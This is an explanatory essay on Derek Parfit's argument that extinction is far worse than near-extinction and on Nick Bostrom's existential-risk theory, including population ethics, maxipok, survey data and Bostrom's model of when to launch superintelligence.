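# Nick Bostrom's existential-risk theory and Derek Parfit's extinction argument

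## Parfit's argument that extinction is far worse than near-extinction

Derek Parfit (1942–2017) was a British moral philosopher who wrote about personal identity, rationality and the ethics of future generations. Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher, for many years at Oxford, whose theory of existential risk covers risks that Earth-originating intelligent life will go extinct prematurely or that its potential will be permanently and drastically destroyed. Both hold that the greatest loss in human extinction would be the future. Parfit argued for this briefly at the end of the main text of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that Bostrom quoted at length in 2013.

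The argument and most of the disputes about it use a few terms from ethics and decision theory. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives and the certainty of saving one. The gamble saves 100 lives in expectation, so someone who maximises expected value takes it, even though it has a 90 per cent chance of saving nobody.

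Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it and whenever they live. It treats wellbeing as an aggregative value, one that adds up across lives, so two similar lives count twice as much as one. Someone can accept aggregative value without being a utilitarian, for instance by holding that rights limit what people may do to increase the total. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson, whom Parfit discusses, held that making people happy is good but creating happy people is morally neutral.

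### Three outcomes and two gaps

Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He ranks peace best and extinction worst. He believes the gap between the two wars is "very much greater" than the gap between peace and the first war, though he expects most people to think the opposite. Their answer is natural for anyone who counts deaths, since the first war kills 99 of every 100 people the second would kill.

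Parfit notes that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If humanity does not destroy itself, everything so far may be a tiny fraction of civilised history. He compares that possible history to a day of which only a fraction of a second has passed. (If a billion years were a day, five thousand years would be about four tenths of a second.) Extinction would prevent the rest of that history, but a war with survivors might not.

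A little arithmetic shows how much of the billion years the argument needs, and what it takes for granted. Let N be the number of people now alive, F the number who would live later if peace continued, and r the share of that future which the survivors of the 99 per cent war would still bring about. Suppose that all these lives are about equally good. Then the losses are:

- between peace and near-extinction: 0.99N + (1 − r)F
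- between near-extinction and extinction: 0.01N + rF

The gap between near-extinction and extinction is the greater one when (2r − 1)F is more than 0.98N. If the survivors recover completely, r is 1, and the future only needs to contain about as many people as are alive today. At present birth rates, that many people would be born in less than a century. If r is below one half, however, no future is long enough, because the war has already destroyed most of what extinction would destroy. One can read r as an expected value, so survivors with an 80 per cent chance of full recovery and a 20 per cent chance of dying out have an r of 0.8. Parfit does not argue for recovery in the passage, although his conclusion depends on it more than on the future lasting a billion years.

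### Lost happiness and lost achievements

Parfit thinks that two very different groups would share his judgement, and that both would appeal to the same fact about time. One group is classical utilitarians, for whom destroying humanity would be bad because it would vastly reduce the possible sum of happiness. According to Parfit, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the destruction of humanity the greatest of all conceivable crimes.

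Sidgwick (1907) raises the subject in *The Methods of Ethics* through the example of celibacy. He asks whether an act can be right for one person when it would be disastrous for everyone to do it, and remarks that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view. He still considers celibacy permissible, because nobody fears that it will spread so far. Since nobody in this example dies early, the only loss is the people who would have lived later. The example therefore isolates the loss that matters to Parfit better than a nuclear war does.

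Sidgwick favours human survival only because he accepts the general opinion that human life contains, on average, more happiness than misery. He sees nothing desirable in the mere existence of human organisms, however long it lasts, and says that if all life were as undesirable as some parts of it have been, he would judge its preservation bad. The utilitarian case against extinction therefore depends on a prediction that future lives will be good on balance, and this prediction matters more the more future lives there could be.

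Parfit's other group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness. These people care about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, which Parfit describes as an advance towards a wholly just world-wide community. They would regard extinction as extremely bad because the highest achievements of these kinds still lie ahead. Parfit thinks progress is most likely in his own subject, non-religious ethics. He says that many people have studied it systematically only since about 1960, which makes it the least advanced of the arts and sciences, and that it is therefore not irrational to have high hopes for it.

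Suppose one judges a history by the best things people achieve in it, rather than by its total happiness. A million more years of contented mediocrity would add almost nothing, while a few centuries of better science and a just society would add a great deal. If civilisation recovers from a war that kills 99 per cent of people, it reaches those achievements late, whereas extinction prevents them altogether. This argument does not require adding up lives or assuming that the future will be enormous.

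The argument from achievement supports Parfit's conclusion only if achievements are, as he puts it for this group, what matters most. Someone who also cares about the deaths of billions has to weigh the two. Parfit took the phrase "ideal goods" from Sidgwick, who described the view only to reject it. Sidgwick thought that, on cool reflection, we can justify the importance we give to knowledge, beauty or freedom only by their contribution to the happiness of sentient beings. If he was right, the argument from achievement reduces to the argument from happiness.

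### The missing theory of population

A defender of a person-affecting view will object to the utilitarian argument on the grounds that people who never exist because of extinction cannot be worse off. On this view, the only difference between near-extinction and extinction is the deaths of the last 1 per cent, so most people's answer to Parfit's comparison is correct.

Parfit had spent much of the book's fourth part attacking this way of thinking. One of his cases is a policy he calls Depletion, which greatly lowers the quality of life in the further future. A policy on that scale also changes when people conceive their children, and a child conceived more than a month or so earlier or later would have been a different child. Parfit argues that after three centuries, everyone in the community owes their existence to the choice of policy. Their lives are worth living, so Depletion isn't worse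 for any of them, yet it is plainly a bad policy. Parfit calls this the Non-Identity Problem and infers that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

This removes an obstacle to his view of extinction but does not establish it. People will exist whether or not the community chooses Depletion, so one can object to Depletion because those who live are worse off than the others who would have lived. Extinction leaves no later people to compare with those who would have lived. Judging it therefore requires a principle for comparing outcomes with different numbers of people, and Parfit could not find a satisfactory one.

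The total utilitarian has such a principle, but Parfit finds its consequences very hard to accept. If ten billion people each have an excellent quality of life, say 100 units, they have 1,000 billion units in total. Two thousand billion people with one unit each, whose lives are barely worth living, have twice that total, so the total principle ranks the larger population higher. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

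Ranking outcomes by average wellbeing avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it implies that if Adam and Eve had lived blissfully and had no children, that history would have been better than one in which millions of people live almost as well. Parfit thought this implausible. He also tried wider person-affecting principles, on which causing someone to exist can benefit that person. Those that sum the benefits lead back to the Repugnant Conclusion, and those that average them have the same faults as the average principle.

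Parfit called the principle he was looking for "Theory X". It had to solve the Non-Identity Problem and the Mere Addition Paradox, and avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and the Absurd Conclusion. The Mere Addition Paradox starts by adding people with worthwhile lives, at no cost to anyone, and leads by plausible steps to something like the Repugnant Conclusion. The Absurd Conclusion follows from capping the value of extra good lives within any one period but not the badness of extra bad ones. Parfit admitted that he had failed to find Theory X, and hoped that others would succeed.

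Later work has not settled the matter. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) report formal proofs that no theory can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without giving up something else. In *The Repugnant Conclusion*, Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) point out that it is a problem for many moral theories besides total utilitarianism. Spears (2021) summarised a joint statement by 29 philosophers, economists and demographers, who agreed that an adequate population ethics need not avoid the conclusion, some because they think it is true and others because they think it makes no sense.

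Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, are more hopeful, and argue that Parfit's last papers contain the parts of a Theory X. One part is the claim that anyone's existence is in itself good if their life is worth living, and that this goodness does not diminish as numbers grow. Another is a person-affecting principle on which one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have benefited the people who existed in that other outcome. Both count against extinction, so Parfit could change his mind about person-affecting principles and keep his judgement about the end of humanity. He kept that judgement, writing in *On What Matters* (Parfit, 2017) that what matters most now is how we respond to risks to humanity's survival.

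The missing theory leaves the utilitarian version of the 1984 argument vulnerable, because Parfit himself rejects the principle it rests on. But the Repugnant Conclusion is about trading quality of life for numbers of people, and a longer history need not make anyone's life worse. One can refuse that trade and still think that a thousand more good centuries would be better than none. Parfit thought so, but he had no general principle from which to derive it. The argument from achievement avoids this problem because it does not depend on how many people there are.

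### What most people believe

Parfit guessed that most people would disagree with him, and nobody tested this for 35 years. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two. Of the 257 people in the British sample who read this plain wording, 213 gave that ranking, and only 50 of those 213 (23.5 per cent) said the difference between near-extinction and extinction was greater.

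Schubert and colleagues replaced Parfit's "peace" because of its pleasant associations, left the cause of the catastrophe open, and lowered the death toll from 99 to 80 per cent to make recovery more believable. The lower toll also divides the deaths 80 to 20 instead of 99 to 1, which should make it easier to side with Parfit, but most people did not.

Other participants read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe killed nobody but left people unable to have children. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the fourth, humanity would have a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way, if it survived. The table gives the percentage of participants with the expected ranking who found the gap between near-extinction and extinction greater.

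| Wording | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23.5 | 18.8 | 36.9 | 85.7 |
| Zebras | 44.3 | 34.6 | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 46.6 | 28.8 | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50.3 | 39.5 | – | – |
| Utopian future | 76.7 | 66.9 | 76.8 | 94.6 |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long run. The figures fit that explanation, with some reservations. The sterilisation version comes close to Sidgwick's universal refusal to have children, yet most people still did not side with Parfit, and among Americans the result did not differ significantly from the plain wording. The reminder also gave participants a good part of Parfit's argument by telling them that humanity could recover and go on to a long future. Even then, the British were evenly divided and most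 Americans still disagreed with him. Only the utopian version produced clear majorities for Parfit's view among the public, and it describes a world without war, crime or sadness, which is far more than a habitable planet.

Schubert, in a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, concludes that Parfit's prediction was right and that the judgement behind it is unstable. Neither finding shows which gap is greater. Parfit said from the outset that most people would disagree with him, so a majority against him does not refute his view. The majorities in the utopian version do not vindicate him either, because those participants were judging a much rosier case. Each wording draws attention to either the victims or the future, and the moral question is how much weight each deserves. The near-unanimity in the table's last column is even weaker evidence, because it comes from 28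 people under the plain wording and 37 under the utopian one, all of whom had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

In five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, Coleman and colleagues asked whether extinction would be bad, how likely it is and how high a priority its prevention should be. They did not ask participants to make Parfit's comparison. Between 66 and 70 per cent said that extinction within the next century would be bad, and fewer than 10 per cent said it would be good. The reasons that Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of the dying. The loss of progress is close to what Parfit's second group cares about, so people are familiar with the thought even if it does not decide their answers to his comparison.

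When asked about extinction risk alone, 62.7 per cent of one American sample agreed that reducing it should be society's very highest priority. But when another sample ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and thought it would have to be 30 per cent to deserve top priority. Among Chinese respondents, the medians were 15 and 40 per cent.

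Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these judgements. Some participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people, which lowered the median chance of extinction they required before making its prevention the top priority from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, but did not change how they ranked extinction against other issues. Another group received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, with practice problems, and their priorities did not change either. They may have been unable to apply the method to extinction, may already have been reasoning in roughly that way, or may have held priorities that such calculations do not affect. The studies cannot distinguish these explanations. They also did not closely examine how far people favour those already alive, the point on which Parfit and defenders of a person-affecting view disagree.

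## Bostrom's argument: the size of the future and the maxipok rule

Parfit expected the Earth to remain habitable for another billion years, but he did not estimate how many people might live in the future or draw a rule of conduct from his comparison. Bostrom did both, in papers published in 2002, 2003 and 2013. Only the 2013 paper mentions Parfit.

### What Bostrom cited, and when

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom set out the concept of existential risk, with a definition that hardly changed in his later work. Most of the paper is a catalogue of such risks, including nuclear war, engineered viruses and badly programmed superintelligence. It also introduces maxipok, his rule of thumb for moral action. None of its 104 references is to Parfit. For the ethics of human extinction, Bostrom refers readers to a chapter of John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996). He mentions the size of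 the future only in passing, noting that the harm is greater if future generations count, by a factor that depends on how much one discounts later benefits.

A year later, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how much value the future could contain. The paper does not mention Parfit in its text, notes or acknowledgements. The closest it comes is a footnote observing that actions with a significant effect on the future also change which people will exist, which is the fact behind Parfit's Non-Identity Problem. Parfit may still have influenced Bostrom, but the 2003 argument compares colonizing space late with never colonizing it, rather than comparing two disasters as Parfit does.

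In 2011 Bostrom drafted a longer treatment, *The concept of existential risk*. By December he had substantially rewritten it, as a LessWrong post reported that month, and renamed it *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity*. Only the new abstract mentions maxipok. In the journal version, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom quotes Parfit's comparison at length, adopts his figure of a billion years, and thanks him for comments and discussion. The quotation may have already been in the drafts.

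Bostrom introduces the quotation by saying that Parfit "made a similar point", which notes a similarity without crediting Parfit as his source. He omits the sentences in which Parfit says that two very different groups would share his view, and he ends the quotation before Parfit gives their reasons, lost happiness and lost achievements. Bostrom's own calculations assume that value is aggregative, that lives usually have significant positive value, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. He calls this a simplified version of one class of moral theories and does not defend it against the others. It is close to the total principle, whose consequences Parfit found hard to accept.

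### Why safety comes before speed

The 2003 paper starts from the energy that stars pour into empty space. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support worthwhile lives, so every year of delay in colonising space has a cost, which Bostrom calls astronomical waste. He estimates the cost for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, on the assumption that the inhabitants would be simulated minds running on computers:

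- 10¹³ stars (ten trillion), each powering 10⁴² computer operations per second, give 10⁵⁵ operations per second.
- At 10¹⁷ operations per second for each human brain, that is enough for 10³⁸ people at a time.
- If a life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second.

The figure for a star's computing power comes from the futurist Robert Bradbury and presupposes advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom gives a biological estimate for readers who doubt that simulated people are possible. If 10¹⁰ people lived around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than 10¹³ lives.

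These numbers seem to show that a utilitarian should hurry technology along by any means available. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because haste can raise the risk that nobody colonises space at all. Suppose that a colonised supercluster would produce value at a steady rate for T years, and that the chance of ever colonising it is p. A delay of d years forfeits d/T of the total, but only if colonisation would have happened, so the expected loss is p × d/T. Raising the chance of colonisation by Δp gains Δp of the total. The gain and the loss are equal when

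d = Δp × T / p.

If T is a billion years, Δp is one percentage point and p is close to 1, the break-even delay is about 10 million years. If p is one half, the delay is 20 million years. Bostrom puts the break-even delay at over 10 million years, whereas the delays people can realistically cause or prevent last years or decades.

The number of lives lost per second cancels out of this result. Safety takes priority because the future could be very long compared with any likely delay, and this would still be true if each star supported a single village. Bostrom goes too far when he says that even the slightest effect on the probability of colonisation outweighs any effect on its timing. On his assumptions, cutting the risk by one in a trillion is worth about nine hours of delay, so bringing colonisation forward by a day would be better.

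He also says that the conclusion can survive some discounting of future goods, but the rate would have to be very low. At 1 per cent a year, a steady stream of value lasting a billion years is worth only about 100 times its first year, and cutting the risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of about one year instead of 10 million. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject this kind of discounting. He accepts that anyone with a person-affecting view would have to balance safety against speed, but for a standard utilitarian he reduces the whole duty of maximising expected value to "Minimize existential risk!"

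### How many lives are at stake

By 2013 Bostrom was estimating the total size of the future instead of the rate of loss. His smallest estimate leaves out space travel and simulated minds. If the Earth remains habitable for a billion years, as Parfit supposed, and can sustain a billion people at a time, it can support 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, therefore has an expected value of 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

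The paper's notes give two larger estimates. One is for biological humans living throughout the part of the universe that Earth-originating life could reach, a sphere with a radius of 4.74 gigaparsecs (about 15 billion light-years). At the density Bostrom gives, this sphere contains about 6 × 10⁵¹ kilograms of ordinary matter. Dividing this mass by 100, his "luminosity ratio" for stars, and then by the mass of the Sun gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ stars. He assumes that one star in 1,000 has a planet on which a billion people could live for a billion years. The result is 3 × 10¹⁶ planets with 10¹⁸ life-years each, or 3 × 10³⁴ total life-years, which Bostrom reports as a lower bound of 10³⁴.

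The other estimate concerns whole-brain emulations, computer programs that reproduce the workings of a human brain. A star that powers 10⁴² operations per second can run 10²⁵ emulations at once, which adds up to 5 × 10³⁴ years of experience over an average stellar lifetime of 5 billion years. Multiplying by 3 × 10¹⁹ stars gives 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ life-years, which Bostrom reports as 10⁵⁴.

A year after the paper, Bostrom published a still larger estimate in his book *Superintelligence*. In the passage, which LessWrong reproduces under the title *How big is the cosmic endowment*, he imagines self-replicating probes travelling at 50 to 99 per cent of the speed of light. The probes build structures around the stars they reach to capture most of the starlight and use it for computing. Bostrom concludes that at least 10⁵⁸ human lives are at stake if the observable universe contains no other civilisations.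 *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, gives the corresponding computation as 10⁸⁵ operations.

| Estimate | Potential lives of a century each | Expected lives from cutting risk by a millionth of a percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth (2013) | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ |
| Biological humans in the accessible universe (2013) | 10³² | 10²⁴ |
| Whole-brain emulations (2013) | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁴ |
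| Whole-brain emulations (2014) | 10⁵⁸ | 10⁵⁰ |

Bostrom's 2013 paper appears to contain a slip that understates his case by a factor of ten billion. He supposes that his estimate of 10⁵² lives has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and considers cutting the risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. He values this cut at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but the product of 10⁵², 10⁻² and 10⁻²⁰ is 10³⁰.

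He also equates 10⁵⁴ life-years with 10⁷¹ operations, which allows 10¹⁷ operations for each year of experience. Elsewhere he allows that many for each second, so he seems to have left out the number of seconds in a year. The total should be about 5 × 10⁷⁸. Neither slip weakens the argument, since one makes the result too small and the other affects a number he doesn't use in the valuation.

The last column of the table assumes that humanity would go on to realise its potential if it escaped the risk in question, and this assumption matters more than either slip. Bostrom recognises that a proper estimate needs the probability of later ruin. If people used only a thousandth of the Earth's potential, the 10⁸ lives in the first row would fall to 10⁵. That is still a large number of lives for so small a change in risk, but it is much less than astronomical, and most of the enormous numbers come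 from space colonisation and digital minds.

Bostrom infers from these products that one might rank the tiniest reduction in existential risk above the certain saving of a billion lives. On the estimate for the Earth alone, saving a billion lives is worth as much as reducing existential risk by one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. He therefore thinks that the effect of saving a billion people on existential risk, whether good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the direct benefit to them. In a note, he concedes that theories which add up value in this way have unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances.

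### The maxipok rule

Bostrom's practical proposal, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", by which he means any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He worded the rule almost identically in 2002 and 2013 but argued for it differently. In 2002, before he had published any estimate of the future's size, he argued that the danger was both enormous and likely, and thought it misguided to put the probability of existential catastrophe below 25 per cent. In 2013 he reported that people who had studied the question typically put the probability at 10 to 20 per cent for the century, and argued that so much was at stake that even a small probability would matter.

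In both papers, Bostrom calls maxipok at best a rule of thumb, because there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. The 2013 version applies to people acting out of "impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", so it does not require parents to neglect their children. It is meant to set priorities among altruistic projects. Bostrom suspects that people devote too much of their limited altruism to projects that feel good, and reducing existential risk gives little such satisfaction because the risks are not yet hurting anyone.

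Despite its similar name, maxipok is very different from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. No action can rule out extinction. Bostrom's example is a change in the vacuum of space that could have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach the Earth at any moment. The worst case of every action is therefore that everyone is about to die, so under maximin we should do whatever would be most enjoyable in that case. Bostrom says this implies that we should all start partying. Under maxipok, we compare actions only by how probable they make an acceptable outcome, regardless of how good their worst cases are.

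The rule also ignores differences among acceptable outcomes, which is why Bostrom described it as a kind of satisficing, or settling for good enough. If one policy has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and another has an 89 per cent chance, maxipok selects the safer one. But if a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the riskier policy has the higher expected value once its successful futures are more than about 1.1 per cent better. Maxipok is thus a good guide to expected value when the available actions mainly change the odds of catastrophe, but not when they mainly change how well things go otherwise. Bostrom allows for this in general terms, claiming only that the right decision simplifies to maxipok "given certain assumptions".

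### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Which outcomes are OK depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom includes much more than extinction. In 2002 he sorted the possibilities into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot. In the 2013 paper he gave the categories more sober names and defined them in terms of technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum.

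| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | A disaster kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Civilisation collapses and never recovers |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that permits only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can put it right | Machines without consciousness replace people |
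| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, which later events permanently destroy | A hostile extraterrestrial civilisation attacks |

"Humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species *Homo sapiens*. If people changed themselves so much that they became another species, Bostrom would not necessarily regard it as a loss, and he thinks permanently preventing such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe. He also counts a civilisation as an existential success if it realises a reasonably large part of its potential and then goes extinct when the stars die.

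Bostrom's classification extends Parfit's reasoning to futures with survivors. If extinction is so bad mainly because it destroys the future, then an event that destroys the future but spares the people is nearly as bad. Parfit's second outcome, the war that kills 99 per cent of people, is a terrible disaster but not an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuild. It becomes an existential catastrophe, of the type Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, if they live on indefinitely in the ruins.

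Bostrom briefly discusses the chance of recovery, which Parfit did not. He gives no probability, but he thinks one might expect people eventually to rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain what would stop them. For example, the war might have destroyed some critical resource, or tiny groups might have learned how to bring down any civilisation, and nobody could erase the knowledge. In 2002 he had sounded less confident, warning that survivors might lack the easily mined coal, oil and minerals that their ancestors used.

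In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves agrees that a definition limited to extinction would leave out cases that worry analysts of existential risk at least as much. But the broader definition requires value judgements, because the facts alone can establish extinction or stagnation but not that a future is flawed or ruined. Two people who both follow maxipok may therefore support opposite policies because they disagree about whether a particular future would be flawed or splendid.

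Given this uncertainty, Bostrom recommends that humanity keep its options open. We may not yet know which outcomes are best, or even be able to imagine them, so he wants our descendants to have better judgement, greater power and uncorrupted values. On this view, even a perfectly reliable genie would be dangerous, because humanity could agree to wish for a future that looked ideal at the time but was in fact dismal. The advice works as long as people can agree on what counts as better judgement and uncorrupted values, which again requires some judgement about value.

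### Reasons that do not depend on adding up lives

Bostrom also looks for support outside utilitarianism. In 2003 he broadened the argument only slightly, allowing that value might lie in friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, as long as a significant part of it added up across lives. In his 2013 paper he goes further, quoting the philosopher Robert Adams's 1989 review of *Reasons and Persons*. Adams proposes, as a better basis for ethics in this area, a commitment to the future of humanity as "a vast project, or network of overlapping ...", which includes a more just society, the search for knowledge, and artistic and cultural traditions.

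These are nearly the same achievements that mattered to Parfit's second group, whose argument Bostrom left out of his quotation. But that group cares most about the highest achievements, which lie in the future, while Adams cares about continuity with the present and the past, including particular traditions in all their accidental variety and people's hopes for their grandchildren. An existential catastrophe would end the project or drastically curtail it, so Adams has a strong reason to prevent one. A distant civilisation of emulated minds with no connection to human history might mean little to him, although emulated minds account for nearly all the lives in Bostrom's largest estimates.

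Bostrom also argues more briefly that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many people's strong preferences, that it might violate a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, and that a religious believer might expect God to be displeased if people destroyed his creation. He finds it plausible that most of the world's population would favour reducing existential risk after reasonable deliberation. Coleman and colleagues tried brief training in expected value and found no effect, but such training is not the kind of deliberation Bostrom has in mind.

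All of these are reasons to prevent existential catastrophe, but none of them makes reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point worth a hundred million lives. To reach that figure, Bostrom still needs to add up the value of future lives. He acknowledges that moral theories may differ substantially on how bad an existential catastrophe would be and how much priority preventing it deserves. He cites James Lenman, who argued that it largely does not matter when humanity goes extinct, as long as it is not too soon.

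## Where critics disagree with Bostrom

Bostrom's conclusion depends on four assumptions besides a large future. The lives that extinction would prevent must count as a loss, and later catastrophes must be unlikely. The difference between catastrophe and safety must outweigh other differences between futures, and expected value must remain a sound guide when probabilities are very small. Philosophers have disputed all four, and Bostrom has raised some of the difficulties himself.

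### Lives that never begin

On a person-affecting view, the people who would have lived after an extinction lose nothing, because they never exist. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar result from contractualism, the theory that right conduct follows principles nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that only the pain, deaths and psychological trauma of existing people can make extinction wrong. Her view excludes the loss of both civilisation and future people, so neither of Parfit's two groups could accept it.

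The philosopher Jeff McMahan takes the opposite view in "Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation", his 2024 Philip and Franciszka Merlan Lecture at Scripps College. He considers extinction the worst of all practically possible outcomes and wants to explain why. He starts from Jonathan Glover's example of a pill that makes everyone alive as well off as possible but leaves them infertile. If everyone takes the pill, nobody who ever exists is worse off. If taking it is still bad, it must be bad because of the people who would otherwise have had good lives. McMahan infers that merely possible people matter for their own sake, and that a good life benefits the person who has it.

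Melinda Roberts replied to him at an Oxford conference in June 2025. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025), she agrees that possible people matter but denies that all their losses do. Under her "loss distinction thesis", a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists at some time in that outcome. A miserable child's suffering therefore counts against the world the child lives in, but the good life missed by a child who is never born has no moral weight, because that child doesn't exist in the world where the loss occurs. The thesis supports the common belief that we have a reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. McMahan rejects that belief because he thinks as much is at stake for the happy child as for the miserable one.

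Roberts also resists the compromise view that unborn lives count a little. She argues that someone who leaves a kitten to suffer does not make up for it by bringing twenty happy kittens into existence. The compromise would be enough to support Bostrom's argument, because on his smallest estimate, 10¹⁶ future lives, unborn people would together outweigh everyone alive today even if each counted for only a millionth as much.

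McMahan's best case against Roberts concerns a distant planet that we could populate. Most of the settlers would have good lives, but a minority would certainly be wretched. If their misery counts and the others' happiness doesn't, it seems we must leave the planet empty. Roberts answers that settling it is permissible because each possible person would face a favourable gamble, like a child whose parent chooses a risky treatment that will probably help. Yet she also holds that the world with the settlers is worse than the world without them. Any long human future will contain some wretched lives, so the same reasoning implausibly implies that it would be a worse outcome than painless extinction, other things being equal.

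McMahan presents a dilemma for his own position too. If the reason to create a happy person is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many people think. If that reason is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept. Bostrom could reply that a weak reason becomes strong when multiplied by 10¹⁶ people, but this works only for someone who already adds up value across lives. Roberts's side still has to make it credible that the settled planet is the worse world, and McMahan's side has to say how strong the duty to have children is.

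### Speed and safety for people alive now

In 2003, Bostrom asked what someone who held the person-affecting view should do, without trying to refute the view itself. If nobody now alive will live to benefit from space colonisation, sudden extinction would deprive each existing person of about 40 years of life. Bostrom compares this disaster in scale to world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else.

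But medical advances might keep some people alive long enough to enjoy the enormous future, and Bostrom thinks it unwarranted to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent. If extra years and greater mental powers do not lose their value as they accumulate, even a 1 per cent chance has an astronomical expected value for existing people. That gives them a much stronger reason to avoid extinction, but also a reason to hurry, because anyone who dies of old age before the technology arrives will miss that future. A person-affecting utilitarian, unlike a total utilitarian, therefore has to weigh speed against safety.

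Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on this trade-off for AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares launching such a system to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful launch would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

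(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumed medical progress. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be one third.

In the next model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. The annual death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and declines exponentially at rate r. The launch date that maximises expected years of life is

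t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this is negative. It follows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), however high it was at the start. The formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
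| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 4 years | 5 years |

An early launch is favoured when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. When the risk is already low, the average person loses about 2.4 per cent of what success would bring for each year of delay, so cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies waiting about five months. In Bostrom's 2003 paper, the same cut justified a wait of more than 10 million years for a total utilitarian. Almost all of the difference comes from counting people who do not yet exist.

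In Bostrom's variations on the model, discounting later years of life usually lengthens the delay, and expecting a better quality of life after the launch shortens it. The old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier date than people who are comfortable and secure. Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

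Bostrom notes in a footnote that x could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that the launch would kill. On this reading, the model treats a 99 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 99 per cent of people, and the deaths of the last 1 per cent make up only a hundredth of the total loss. Parfit expected most people to see those last deaths this way, and he thought this was a great mistake.

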